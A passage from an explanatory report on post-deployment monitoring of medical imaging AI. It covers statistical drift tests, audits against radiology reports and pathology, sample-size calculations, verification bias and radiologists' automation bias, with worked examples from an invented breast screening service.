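The scores may stay the same while the images change. To compare two groups of images, software first passes each one through a neural network that reduces it to a list of numbers, called features. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, use a test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It works in three steps:

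1. It measures the similarity of two images a and b as k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ), where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between their features and σ sets how fast similarity fades with distance (this σ isn't the sigma of the control chart). Identical images get 1 and very different ones get nearly 0.
2. It calculates MMD² = average k within the baseline + average k within the new images − 2 × average k between the two groups.
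3. It shuffles all the images into two random groups, recalculates MMD² and repeats this many times. The share of shuffles that give at least the original value is the p-value, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as a detection.

If the average similarity is 0.8 among the old images, 0.8 among the new images, and 0.6 between the two groups, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − (2 × 0.6), or 0.4. If the new images look just like the old ones, MMD² is about zero.

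Another method is to train a second model to tell the new images from the old ones. If it does better than chance, the two sets differ.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the first method on American mammograms from six types of scanner by changing the mix of scanners in the test group. With 250 exams, about six working days for one machine in the invented service, the feature tests detected at least 80% of the changes, except when the network that produced the features was untrained. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the AI's outputs detected 25%. The AI estimated breast density instead of looking for cancer, so its outputs may have been less sensitive to the scanner than those of a screening product. The output test was better than the feature tests at detecting changes in how common a condition was.

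The team used this contrast to tell the two kinds of change apart. Their program estimates the new prevalence from the outputs, then resamples the baseline to match it. If the images still differ from the resampled baseline, something about them has changed; otherwise, prevalence explains the change. With 250 mammography exams, or 500 images of other types, the program correctly identified a change of equipment 89% of the time on average. It can't distinguish new equipment from a new mix of patients, so the hospital has to check the headers and the patients' ages.

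### How many images the tests need

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a Canadian hospital group. They compared the AUC of an AI that detected 14 abnormalities with MMD tests on image features, on the AI's outputs and on both together. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the AUC hardly changed, but the combined test detected the change in the data after a delay.

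They then changed the mix of patients artificially. With 4,000 images in each group, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30% before the test detected it. Nobody knows quite why the thresholds differed. The test was also much less sensitive with smaller samples. With 4,000 images, it detected a 40% increase in men, but with 500 it detected no increase in men, even one of 50%. One machine in the invented service would need five months to produce 4,000 screens.

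Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that accuracy is a poor indicator of whether the data have changed. Their results also suggest that many changes in the data do little harm to the AI's performance. They did not test a scanner upgrade, which might be easier to detect than a small increase in male patients because it alters every image.

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) provides evidence for this. The study used 130,486 photographs of the retina, and training a second model worked best. The table gives the share of changes this method detected after training on 1,000 images from each group.

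| Change in the new images | 50 test images | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only images of merely adequate quality | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Only women | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The detection rate in the last row is no better than chance, since the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Raising the detection rate to 79% took 30,000 training images. Images too poor for a doctor to interpret were much easier to detect, with 100 images for training and about 50 for testing.

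A retinal clinic could therefore detect an obvious camera fault within days. For a subtler change, this method is slow on a single machine because it needs training images. At 800 screens a month, the hypothetical service would need five weeks to collect enough images just to train the second model, whereas it would notice a flag rate of 24% within one week. The MMD test with an already trained network is more practical for a hospital. A manufacturer that receives images from many hospitals has more methods to choose from.

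### Harmless changes that trigger alarms

A sensitive test finds changes that don't matter. In Koch and colleagues' study, the AI detected 66% of serious eye disease in images of adequate quality and 67% in excellent ones, so an alarm that lower image quality was making it miss more disease would have been wrong. The change wasn't entirely harmless, because overall accuracy was 92% on the adequate images and 96% on the excellent ones.

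In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the features inside two chest X-ray models in six ways that the models' final layer does not respond to, so every output stayed the same. A monitor of the features correctly raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor of the outputs correctly raised none.

The team also made 30 ordinary changes to the images, such as blurring them or altering the brightness. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The team measured harm mainly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the true outcome. The average shift in the predicted probabilities best predicted how much this score worsened, and the feature monitor was no better than a simple average. However, a feature measure gave the best estimates of the loss of ranking ability.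 In a follow-up with two other models, the team altered the outputs directly. The output monitor detected the larger shifts, while the feature monitor detected none.

The changes were artificial, and the first two models ranked cases too poorly to meet the study's own quality standard. The experiment still supports treating an alarm from the scores or flags as more urgent than one from the features, because it means the AI's results have already changed. An alarm from the features is a reason to find out what happened to the scanner.

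### A trial in two British hospital groups

Most of this research uses public or archived data on a researcher's computer, but Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, installed a monitoring system inside two National Health Service trusts. "Federated" means the images stay in each hospital and only summary figures leave it. The system ran two commercial chest X-ray products on 898 past X-rays at one site and 564 at the other. Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

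FAMOS looks for unusual images with Hotelling's T²,

T² = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is a simplified list of one image's features, μ is the average list and S describes how the features normally vary together. A high value means that an image is far from the average. At the first site 78 images, or 8.7%, exceeded the limit, and most had a real problem such as poor positioning. The limit was close to the value that one image in ten exceeds, so the system would have flagged nearly that many whatever their quality. The useful result is that the images it chose were often faulty. The number of them says little about the hospital.

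To monitor the AI's outputs, the system used CUSUM charts that adjusted for each patient's age and sex and looked for a doubling or halving of the odds of each finding. It raised four signals, three for one product and one for the other. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study, and the researchers didn't correct for running many charts. A product that reports 20 findings needs 40 charts, two per finding, and would produce about two false alarms even if nothing changed. The four signals may well have been due to chance. Neither product was updated during the study, so the study couldn't show whether the system would detect an update.

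The system also tracked how often readers accepted the AI's findings. Agreement rose at the second site, but no individual reader's rate crossed the limits. Without labels, the rise could reflect either growing skill or too much trust in the AI.

The platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers went to collect the second site's data too late, so they could report the image and output results for only one site. A hospital that discovers in June that something changed in March will want the scores from March, so it should keep scores for at least a year and preferably for as long as it uses the AI.

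### Choosing a baseline

Every method here compares current data with a baseline, so a poorly chosen baseline can make even a good test unreliable. A hospital that uses the manufacturer's test data as its baseline could get an alarm every day from the first, because those data may come from other machines and patients. Rafael-Palou and colleagues tried four baselines for monitoring each site separately.

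| Baseline for each site | Changed batches detected | False alarms on unchanged batches |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own past data | 86.2% | 13.6% |
| Past data from all sites | 90.1% | 34.8% |
| The first batch after the AI went live | 65.7% | 20.1% |
| All sites' data, gradually replaced by the site's own | 81.8% | 20.7% |

The site's own past data gave the best balance. A new site has none, but it can often create some by running the AI on stored images if it knows which machine and software version produced them. The first live batch is easy to use, but it is usually small and may not be typical.

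If a baseline is updated gradually and the AI's scores drift slowly enough, the baseline drifts with them and the alarm never sounds. Rafael-Palou and colleagues updated their baseline only when the test found no change, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. For a locked model, it seems safer to keep the baseline fixed, set a new one after each approved upgrade, and keep the old one on file.

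The AI also has to be performing well during the baseline period. If Aberdeen had gone live with its preset threshold, the AI would have flagged nearly half of cases, and that rate would have looked normal on the hospital's charts. Hospitals should check the AI against confirmed diagnoses before using any period as the baseline.

### False alarms and repeated tests

A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for tests that a hospital runs every week. If the invented service tests six signals weekly on each of five machines, it runs 1,560 tests a year. A 5% rate would produce 78 false alarms, and the staff would soon stop reading them. Three-sigma limits would reduce the number to about four a year.

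The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep a 5% chance of any false alarm in a week, each of the 30 tests can have a false-alarm rate of 0.17%. This makes the tests less sensitive, which Koch and colleagues say partly explains the weaker results of their Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. Requiring two alarms in a row also removes most false alarms, but the service then learns of a real fault a week later.

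The formal tests that Dolin and colleagues propose separate two questions that hospitals often run together. The first test asks whether the data have changed, starting from the assumption that the old and new distributions are equal. If they have, a second test asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount τ, starting from the assumption that

M(before) − M(after) ≤ τ,

where M is a measure such as accuracy. The second test needs labels, but the hospital has to collect them only when the first gives a reason to. For hospitals that run many tests at once, they recommend methods that control the share of alarms that are false as results accumulate.

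This design is sound and would have helped with the four signals in FAMOS, but it is only a proposal, and the paper contains no hospital trial. The tests assume that cases within each period are independent, which is often untrue in real clinics. A mobile unit may spend one week in a retirement town and the next near a university, so its flag rate will vary more than the formula predicts. Feng and colleagues suggest modelling known influences, such as the season, and charting only the remaining variation. A simpler check is to draw the chart for the past year. If several ordinary months fall outside the limits, the limits are too narrow.

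Small groups can also cause false alarms. Noori and colleagues tracked the difference between BEACON's AUC for men and for women over 18-day periods, using patients' real outcomes. In February 2026 the difference reached 0.231, just over the warning level of 0.225, then fell. They attributed the peak to the small number of patients in some periods.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much work each alarm takes to check. Alarms for missing cases or a new version number in a header take only a few minutes, so they can be sensitive, and version-number alarms are almost never false. Checking a change in the flag rate or the scores may take a radiologist's time, so those alarms should be less sensitive. Image features are the hardest signal to interpret, and most hospitals could reasonably leave them to the manufacturer until they have the simpler charts working for every machine.

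## Checking AI results against reports and confirmed diagnoses

A clinical AI can start missing more disease while its input data and the share of cases it flags stay steady, and an obvious shift in its scores may be harmless. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviews 39 publications and describes the link between such indirect signals and an AI's actual performance as highly unpredictable. Only nine of the publications reported any testing or use of a monitoring method in a clinic.

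To find out whether the AI is still accurate, a hospital has to compare its results with what doctors learn about the same patients.

### What to compare the AI with

The Royal College of Radiologists says departments should ideally audit an AI against pathology results or the patient's final outcome, but it accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as a substitute.

| Comparison | Usual delay | Main weakness |
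|---|---|---|
| Clinician's report | Hours or days | The clinician can miss disease too, and may have seen the AI's result |
| Later imaging | Days to years | Only some patients have it, and the disease may be new since the first scan |
| Pathology | Days or weeks | It covers only people who had a biopsy or an operation |
| Patient's outcome | Days to years | Treatment can change it, and some patients move away |

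Reports are quick to obtain but can be badly wrong. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli*, an AI checked 1,534 heart CT scans for blood clots in the lungs and flagged 27. A program that searched the radiologists' reports found a clot mentioned in only 10 of those 27 cases. A second reading of the other 17 scans and their reports confirmed clots in 12. The radiologists had missed 10 of these, and the search program had missed the other two in the reports. The second reading raised the share of the AI's flags counted as correct from 37% to 81%.

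Waiting for outcomes gives a better answer, but the answer may come too late to protect patients. Feng and colleagues suggest also checking the AI against an earlier event. For example, a hospital could test a model that predicts 30-day survival against survival at 5 days. The earlier event doesn't need to be as reliable as one used to judge a new drug, because a false alarm does much less harm here.

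In the invented service, an early estimate of sensitivity will usually be too high because it leaves out the interval cancers. In Aberdeen, Mia flagged 91% of the cancers found by screening but only about a third of the interval cancers.

### The Royal College's pneumothorax audit

The College has published an example protocol for an AI that looks for pneumothorax on chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Under the protocol, the department audits the AI first in shadow mode, when clinicians can't see its results, and again once they can.

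In the simple version, staff collect every X-ray that the AI flagged for pneumothorax over a set period, and a reviewer checks each image and its report. The share of flags that were correct is the positive predictive value. The reviewer also reads the emergency department's notes to see whether its doctors had recognised the pneumothorax before the report arrived. A small department can do this without special software, but can't measure sensitivity this way because nobody looks for cases the AI missed.

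The in-depth version takes four steps:

1. Software searches all the chest X-ray reports for mentions of pneumothorax, ignoring phrases such as "no pneumothorax".
2. Staff match each report to the AI's result for the same X-ray.
3. Where the two disagree, expert radiologists review the case and decide which was right.
4. The team counts the correct and incorrect results and calculates the AI's accuracy.

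Suppose a department audits 2,000 X-rays in shadow mode. The AI flags 60 and the reports mention a pneumothorax in 50, with 42 X-rays in both groups. That leaves 18 flagged only by the AI and 8 positive only in the report. The experts find a pneumothorax in 5 of the 18 and 6 of the 8.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI flags** | 47 | 13 | 60 |
| **AI does not flag** | 6 | 1,934 | 1,940 |
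| **Total** | 53 | 1,947 | 2,000 |

- Sensitivity = 47 / 53 = 89%
- Specificity = 1,934 / 1,947 = 99.3%
- Positive predictive value = 47 / 60 = 78%
- Negative predictive value (the share of unflagged X-rays that are truly clear) = 1,934 / 1,940 = 99.7%
- Enhanced detection rate = 5 / 53 = 9%

Without the expert review, sensitivity would have been 84% and the positive predictive value 70%. The method still counts the AI and the report as correct whenever they agree, so it can't find a pneumothorax that both missed.

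Andersen and colleagues describe a measure called lift, which corrects for how common the disease is by dividing the positive predictive value by the prevalence. In the invented screening service, lift is 6.4% / 0.8%, or 8, so a flagged woman is eight times as likely to have cancer as the average woman screened.

An audit should also count the cases that the AI never analysed. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (2026) evaluated an AI that skipped 21.3% of eligible scans. The AI's sensitivity was 65.6% on the scans it analysed and 60.0% on all eligible scans.

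### How much disagreement is normal

The disagreement rate is the share of cases in which the AI and the clinician reach different findings. It is quick to calculate and needs no expert review. The College gives the example of a department whose disagreement rate for pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audit cycles. The department might then review the disputed cases and monitor all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understands the cause.

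A disagreement rate calculated over all X-rays can miss a serious failure. In the example above, the AI and the reports disagree on 26 of 2,000 X-rays, or 1.3%. If the AI stopped flagging anything, they would disagree on the 50 that the reports call positive, which is only 2.5% and far below a limit of 8%. Counting only the X-rays that either the AI or the report calls positive works much better. The rate is then normally 26 out of 68, or 38%, and would rise to 100% in this failure. The department should also count the two kinds of disagreement separately, because extra AI-only findings suggest false alarms and extra report-only findings suggest missed disease.

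Normal rates of agreement between AI and radiologists vary widely between products. The trade publication Respiratory Therapy reports that an AI for lung clots agreed with radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 scans at Northwell Health, an American hospital group. Agreement was 98.2% on negative scans and 93.8% on positive ones. But in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026), the AI disagreed completely with the radiologists' checked reports in 52.3% of cases and partly in another 31.7%. A tool that finds, classifies and measures nodules can disagree in many more ways than one that answers yes or no. A department therefore needs to base its limit for disagreement on its own first audits.

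### Using language models to read the reports

Keyword searches work poorly because radiologists can describe the same finding in many ways. Large language models handle this variety better, and several teams have tried using them to audit AI.

Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, checked a commercial AI for detecting bleeding inside the skull. They used nine language models to read the conclusions of 29,766 head CT reports from 14 hospitals. Two radiologists then read 1,726 of these conclusions, mostly ones where the AI and the language models disagreed, and found 14% too vague or incomplete to classify. On the rest, the best language model overall had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 72%. It would probably do better on ordinary reports, which are less ambiguous.

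The AI's measured accuracy depended on which language models supplied the labels. For the same AI results, measured sensitivity ranged from 46% to 53% and positive predictive value from 59% to 74%. A hospital should therefore use the same language models in every audit. Some of the AI's apparent misses were probably labelling errors, because the language models often mislabelled scalp swelling as bleeding inside the skull.

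Even rare labelling errors matter when the disease is rare. Suppose a language model wrongly labels 1% of the healthy women in the invented service as having cancer. In a month, it would add about 40 false cancers to the 32 real ones. The AI flags 28 of the real cancers but only about 4 of the false ones, so its sensitivity would appear to be (28 + 4) / 72, or 44%, instead of 88%. Someone should therefore check every report that the language model labels as cancer, which is only about 72 reports a month.

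The hospital also needs to test the language model before relying on it. In *Real World Performance Evaluation*, Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) had three junior doctors label 500 head CT exams by hand. The team used 400 to refine GPT-4o's instructions and kept 100, which senior radiologists had checked, for the final test. They moved on to the full set of 52,719 reports only after that test.

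Running the models costs little. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, trained a small model with downloadable weights to extract the type of bleed, such as recent or old, from head CT reports. On 100 test reports, it had a macro-F1 of 0.845, against 0.850 for GPT-4o. Macro-F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, gives each type of bleed equal weight, and has a maximum of 1. They estimate that labelling a report costs $0.0024 with GPT-4o and $0.00016 on the hospital's own computer. At those prices, the invented service would pay about $10 a month to label its 4,000 monthly reports with GPT-4o, or 64 cents on its own computer.

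Both models labelled too many bleeds as recent and did poorly on old ones, though the test included only six of those.

Converting whole reports into structured data costs more. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) processed 2.1 million German reports on one graphics processor at 1,258 an hour. They estimate that a mid-priced commercial service would have charged about $48,000, or 2.3 cents a report. Junior doctors checked 920 of the results and left 88.7% of the fields unchanged. They found unsupported statements in 1.0% of the X-ray reports and 1.5% of the CT reports. The most common fault in the worst results was missing information. In an audit, a finding missing from the structured data would make a correct flag look like a false alarm.

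The evidence closest to breast screening comes from *Extraction of clinical findings from mammography and breast ultrasound reports* (2026), which used reports in Brazilian Portuguese. A language model scored a macro-F1 of 0.91, and specialists who extracted the same findings by hand scored 0.72. When every item counted equally, the gap narrowed to 0.98 for the model and 0.95 for the specialists, which suggests that the specialists made most of their errors on the rarer findings.

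These studies tested the reading of reports, but *Using a Large Language Model for Postdeployment Monitoring*, an abstract on the website of Aidoc, which sells medical imaging AI, also covers the detection of drift. It compared an AI for lung clots with a language model's reading of 11,999 reports. The two disagreed on 373 scans (3.1%). The monitoring system raised an alarm if the disagreement rate stayed outside its normal range for seven days in a row. A fall of 2–3% in the AI's specificity produced two to three times as many disagreements, and the system could detect this within about three weeks. Most scans show no clot, so even a small fall in specificity creates many false positives. The abstract gives no equivalent figure for a fall in sensitivity.

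### How many cases an audit needs

The number of cases depends on the size of the change that the hospital wants to detect. Two conventional choices are a significance level of 5%, the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and a power of 80%, the chance of detecting a change that is real. To compare two periods, the hospital needs this many cases in each:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

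Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the change, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

If the flag rate rises from 11% to 30%, p̄ is 0.205. The two terms in the brackets are 1.119 and 0.466, so n = 1.585² / 0.19², or about 70 screens.

If sensitivity falls from 91% to 80%, p̄ is 0.855. The two terms in the numerator are 0.976 and 0.413, so n = 1.389² / 0.11², or about 160. All 160 must be women with cancer. At 8 cancers per 1,000 screens, the service needs 160 / 0.008 = 20,000 screens to find them.

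| Change to detect | Needed in each period | Time for the whole service | Time for one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate from 11% to 30% | 70 screens | Less than a day | About two working days |
| Sensitivity from 91% to 80% | 160 cancers (20,000 screens) | 5 months | 25 months |
| Sensitivity from 91% to 86% | 640 cancers (80,000 screens) | 20 months | More than 8 years |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. A service with several years of past results needs fewer, because it already knows its old sensitivity almost exactly. It would need only about 70 cancers from the new period to detect a fall to 80%, and collecting them would take a little over two months.

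Detecting a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8%, the College's example, takes about 330 cases in each audit cycle. With only 100 cases per cycle, the rise would be from three cases to eight, which could easily be chance.

### When doctors check only the flagged cases

Doctors investigate patients who seem likely to be ill, so a hospital learns much less about the patients whom the AI did not flag, which causes verification bias. Suppose the invented service has 160 cancers in five months and the AI flags 140 of them, a true sensitivity of 88%. If the service finds all 140 but only half of the other 20, it would calculate a sensitivity of 140 / 150, or 93%. If the AI then got worse and flagged only 112 of the 160 (70%), the service would find 24 of the 48 unflagged cancers and calculate a sensitivity of 112 / 136, or 82%. The calculated sensitivity would fall by 11 percentage points, although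 the true sensitivity had fallen by almost 18.

The problem is worse if nobody reads the unflagged images. When AI reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, there are no human reports to compare its results with. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal.

Random samples work well for common conditions but take a lot of reading time for rare ones. In the invented service, about one unflagged screen in 890 comes from a woman with cancer. Even at a minute per screen, a radiologist would spend around 15 hours re-reading screens for each missed cancer, and might still not see it.

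If the service re-read only 5% of the unflagged screens and counted each missed cancer in the sample as 20, its monthly estimates of the AI's sensitivity would be unreliable. With about four unflagged cancers a month, most monthly samples would contain none, which would put sensitivity at 100%. A sample with one, in a month with 28 flagged cancers, would put it at 28 / (28 + 20), or 58%. The service would have to combine many months of samples, or sample more heavily just below the threshold, where missed cancers are more likely, and adjust the weights to match.

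The weights must also reflect how staff chose the cases. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested such corrections on streams of data with missing or late labels. In one test, the chance that a case was checked depended on its true answer, but the weights were calculated as if it depended only on the model's decision. The estimate was too high by 0.227 on a scale of 0 to 1. The same mismatch could occur in a hospital if radiologists added suspicious cases to a sample that was supposed to be random.

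In the same paper, filling in the missing labels with estimates removed 79% of the error when labels were both late and incomplete. When labels were late but eventually complete, the uncorrected figure was already nearly right, and the estimates made it worse.

### When the AI influences the report

A radiologist who has seen the AI's result may be swayed by it, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The report is then no longer an independent check on the AI. If the AI misses a pneumothorax and the radiologist accepts its negative result, the X-ray is counted as a correct negative in an audit based on the reports. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their study, where the radiologists could see the AI's results when they wrote their reports.

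The best remedy is blinded reading, in which a second radiologist reads a random sample of images without seeing the AI's result or the first report. This mostly takes radiologists' time. An audit that can detect a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% would need about 330 extra readings per cycle. A less demanding option is to have radiologists record their own finding before they see the AI's result, but this slows every reading and prevents them from using the AI to direct their attention.

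Blinding also matters outside radiology. Feng and colleagues describe an update to a model that predicts delirium in intensive care. Because the diagnosis is partly subjective, the staff assessing patients were not allowed to know the model's predictions.

### When treatment prevents the predicted event

A biopsy can confirm an AI's detection of existing disease, whatever the doctors do next. Predictions of future events are harder to check, because a correct warning may lead to treatment that prevents the event.

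Feng and colleagues use the example of a system that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within the next 30 minutes. Suppose it gives 100 warnings, and 80 of the patients would have had an episode without treatment. Staff give fluids and drugs, which prevent 60 of these episodes. Only 20 patients then have an episode, so 80 warnings look false when only 20 were. The more effective the system is at prompting good treatment, the faster its accuracy will seem to decline.

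Statistically, the best solution is to withhold the AI's predictions for a randomly chosen group of patients and see what happens to them. But those patients lose a warning that might have helped them, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical, regulatory, clinical or practical concerns may rule this out. Collecting enough cases also takes ten times as long if the hospital withholds predictions from only one patient in ten.

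Statisticians can instead estimate what would have happened without treatment, using records of similar patients who did not receive it. This harms nobody, but it works only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, and for continuous monitoring they must do so throughout. Feng and colleagues see no definitive solution yet. When a prediction model seems to be getting worse, the hospital should therefore check whether staff have started acting on more of its warnings before concluding that the model has failed.

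## What clinicians can and cannot catch

An audit can take months to show that an AI has started to miss disease. Until then, the clinicians who use its results are the patients' main protection. Even when clinicians review every result, how well they protect patients depends on what they see, when they see it and how the AI has failed.

### Five ways to involve a person

*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, RadioGraphics, 2026) places human oversight on a spectrum of five arrangements. Definitions vary. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) uses "in the loop" when staff review the AI's output and decide whether to use it, and "on the loop" when the AI acts first and staff check some of its actions afterwards. The five arrangements could look like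 this in the invented breast screening service.

| Human... | What people see | When they can intervene | Failure after an update that they could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A radiologist reads every screen with the AI's result beside it | Before each decision | A surge of false flags, or marks in odd places |
| In a parallel loop | A radiologist reads every screen without the AI's result, and staff then compare the two | When the two disagree, before the woman gets her result | False flags, and cancers that the radiologist found but the AI missed |
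| On the loop | The AI clears low-scoring screens by itself, and staff see alerts, uncertain cases and a sample of the cleared screens | Soon after the AI has acted | A shift in the flag rate, or a missed cancer that happens to be in the sample |
| Over the loop | A manager or committee sees monthly summaries | By changing the threshold or stopping the AI, too late for most of the women affected | A large shift across the whole service |
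| Out of the loop | Nobody looks routinely | After a complaint or an injury | A cancer that causes symptoms months or years later |

For high-stakes imaging, Venugopal and colleagues prefer a human on the loop, as a compromise between the work of checking every result and the risk of checking none. They would also chart the AI's inputs and outputs to support this oversight. In their illustration, the chart for one scanner crosses its limit a week after a software update. The weakness is that the AI has already acted on a week of patients by then.

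Sending doubtful cases to a person first reduces this risk. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (2026) describes such a design for prostate scans. The system passes uncertain scans to a radiologist, and staff can override any result that seems inconsistent with the scan and record why. But an AI that has gone wrong after an upgrade may give low scores rather than uncertain ones.

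The parallel loop is the strongest of the five for a service mainly concerned with missed cancers, because the AI can't influence the radiologist's reading, but it also takes the most work. Most hospitals that review every result do so in the loop, with the AI's answer already on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes this kind of review as insufficient if clinicians can't reliably recognise errors, have too little time to question the results or receive too many results.

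### What clinicians notice early

Clinicians know things that are not in the chart. A radiologist may know that a suspicious mark is a surgical scar, and a nurse may know that a laboratory has just introduced a new test.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, divide the work of spotting changes between clinicians and the committee that oversees the hospital's AI. The committee should track new equipment and review how data will reach each model before a new records system goes live. Clinicians should report:

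- changes in how staff take images or measurements
- new record templates and other changes that the IT department may overlook
- data that end up in the wrong field after an update to the records system
- a model that starts to behave differently for some patients after such an update
- a model that regularly puts the risk too high or too low.

The letter's main example is a sepsis warning model made by Epic, a records-system company, and used at the University of Michigan's hospital. The hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because it was producing spurious alerts. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, so a fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as it had before. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that decided to switch the model off, use the case to show how a model can conflict with clinicians' judgement. They don't record who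 complained first, and the cause was a change in patients rather than in software. Still, too many alerts is the kind of failure that users notice most easily.

Users can also catch a technical mistake that everyone else has missed. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) gives the example of staff forgetting to reconnect one of a model's inputs after a system update. Users may notice problems unrelated to accuracy too, such as a prediction that arrives after the doctor has already decided.

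Davis and colleagues observe that hospitals have long relied by default on users' complaints to find failing models. They would keep complaints as a last resort, because patients may be harmed before anyone notices a problem, and clinicians who have seen a model fail may stop trusting it. Clinicians also can't report a model they don't know exists, and many models run unseen inside the records system.

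### Why reading one case at a time hides a change

Suppose eight radiologists share the invented service's 4,000 monthly screens, and new image processing lowers the scores from one machine. Flags from that machine fall from 88 a month to 24. In a session of 50 screens from all five machines, the average number of flags falls from 5.5 to 4.7. The number often varies between 3 and 8 by chance, so no radiologist could notice the difference.

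The extra cancers the AI misses are no easier to notice. It normally misses about four of the service's 32 cancers a month, or one every two months for each radiologist. The lower scores would make it miss two or three more a month, or about one more for each radiologist every three months. A radiologist who finds one of these extra cancers has no reason to suspect the new software, since the AI has always missed a few. If the radiologist overlooks it too, the screen appears normal.

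A rise in flags is easier to notice, but this depends partly on how the service distributes the screens. If the affected machine's flags rise to 264 a month, a session of 50 screens only from that machine would contain 16 or 17 flags. In a session of screens from different machines, the average would rise only to about 8. Each extra flag also looks ordinary, because most flagged women were healthy even before the upgrade.

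### Automation bias

Even a clinician who looks carefully at each case may accept a wrong result. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

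| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram seem more suspicious than it was.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The AI also made far more mistakes than a product in normal use should. But the experiment resembles a bad upgrade in one way, because the radiologists had learned to trust the system before it began to fail.

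In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a real AI product, made by Lunit. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on these fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers to between 5 and 6.

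The AI had also wrongly marked 14 healthy cases, but the readers' specificity on these cases rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. The AI gives each mark a score, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with three marks that scored 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall in that case without the AI, compared with two with it.

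This was a small pilot study in which the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases and the aided reading always came second. If the pattern holds, a downward shift would be hard to detect, because clinicians are least likely to notice missing flags. A missing flag would also make them less likely to find the cancer. If such a shift lasted a year on one of the invented service's machines and left 29 more cancers unflagged, radiologists would find about 20 of them at a sensitivity of 71%, but only 11 at 39%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the study's cancers were ones that the AI missed even when it was working normally.

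Part of the effect may come from where people look. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the marked areas and less on the rest of the breast. This helps when the marks are right, but people with a narrow focus can miss even large things. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. About 83% of them failed to notice a picture of a gorilla on the last scan, though it was 48 times the size of an average nodule.

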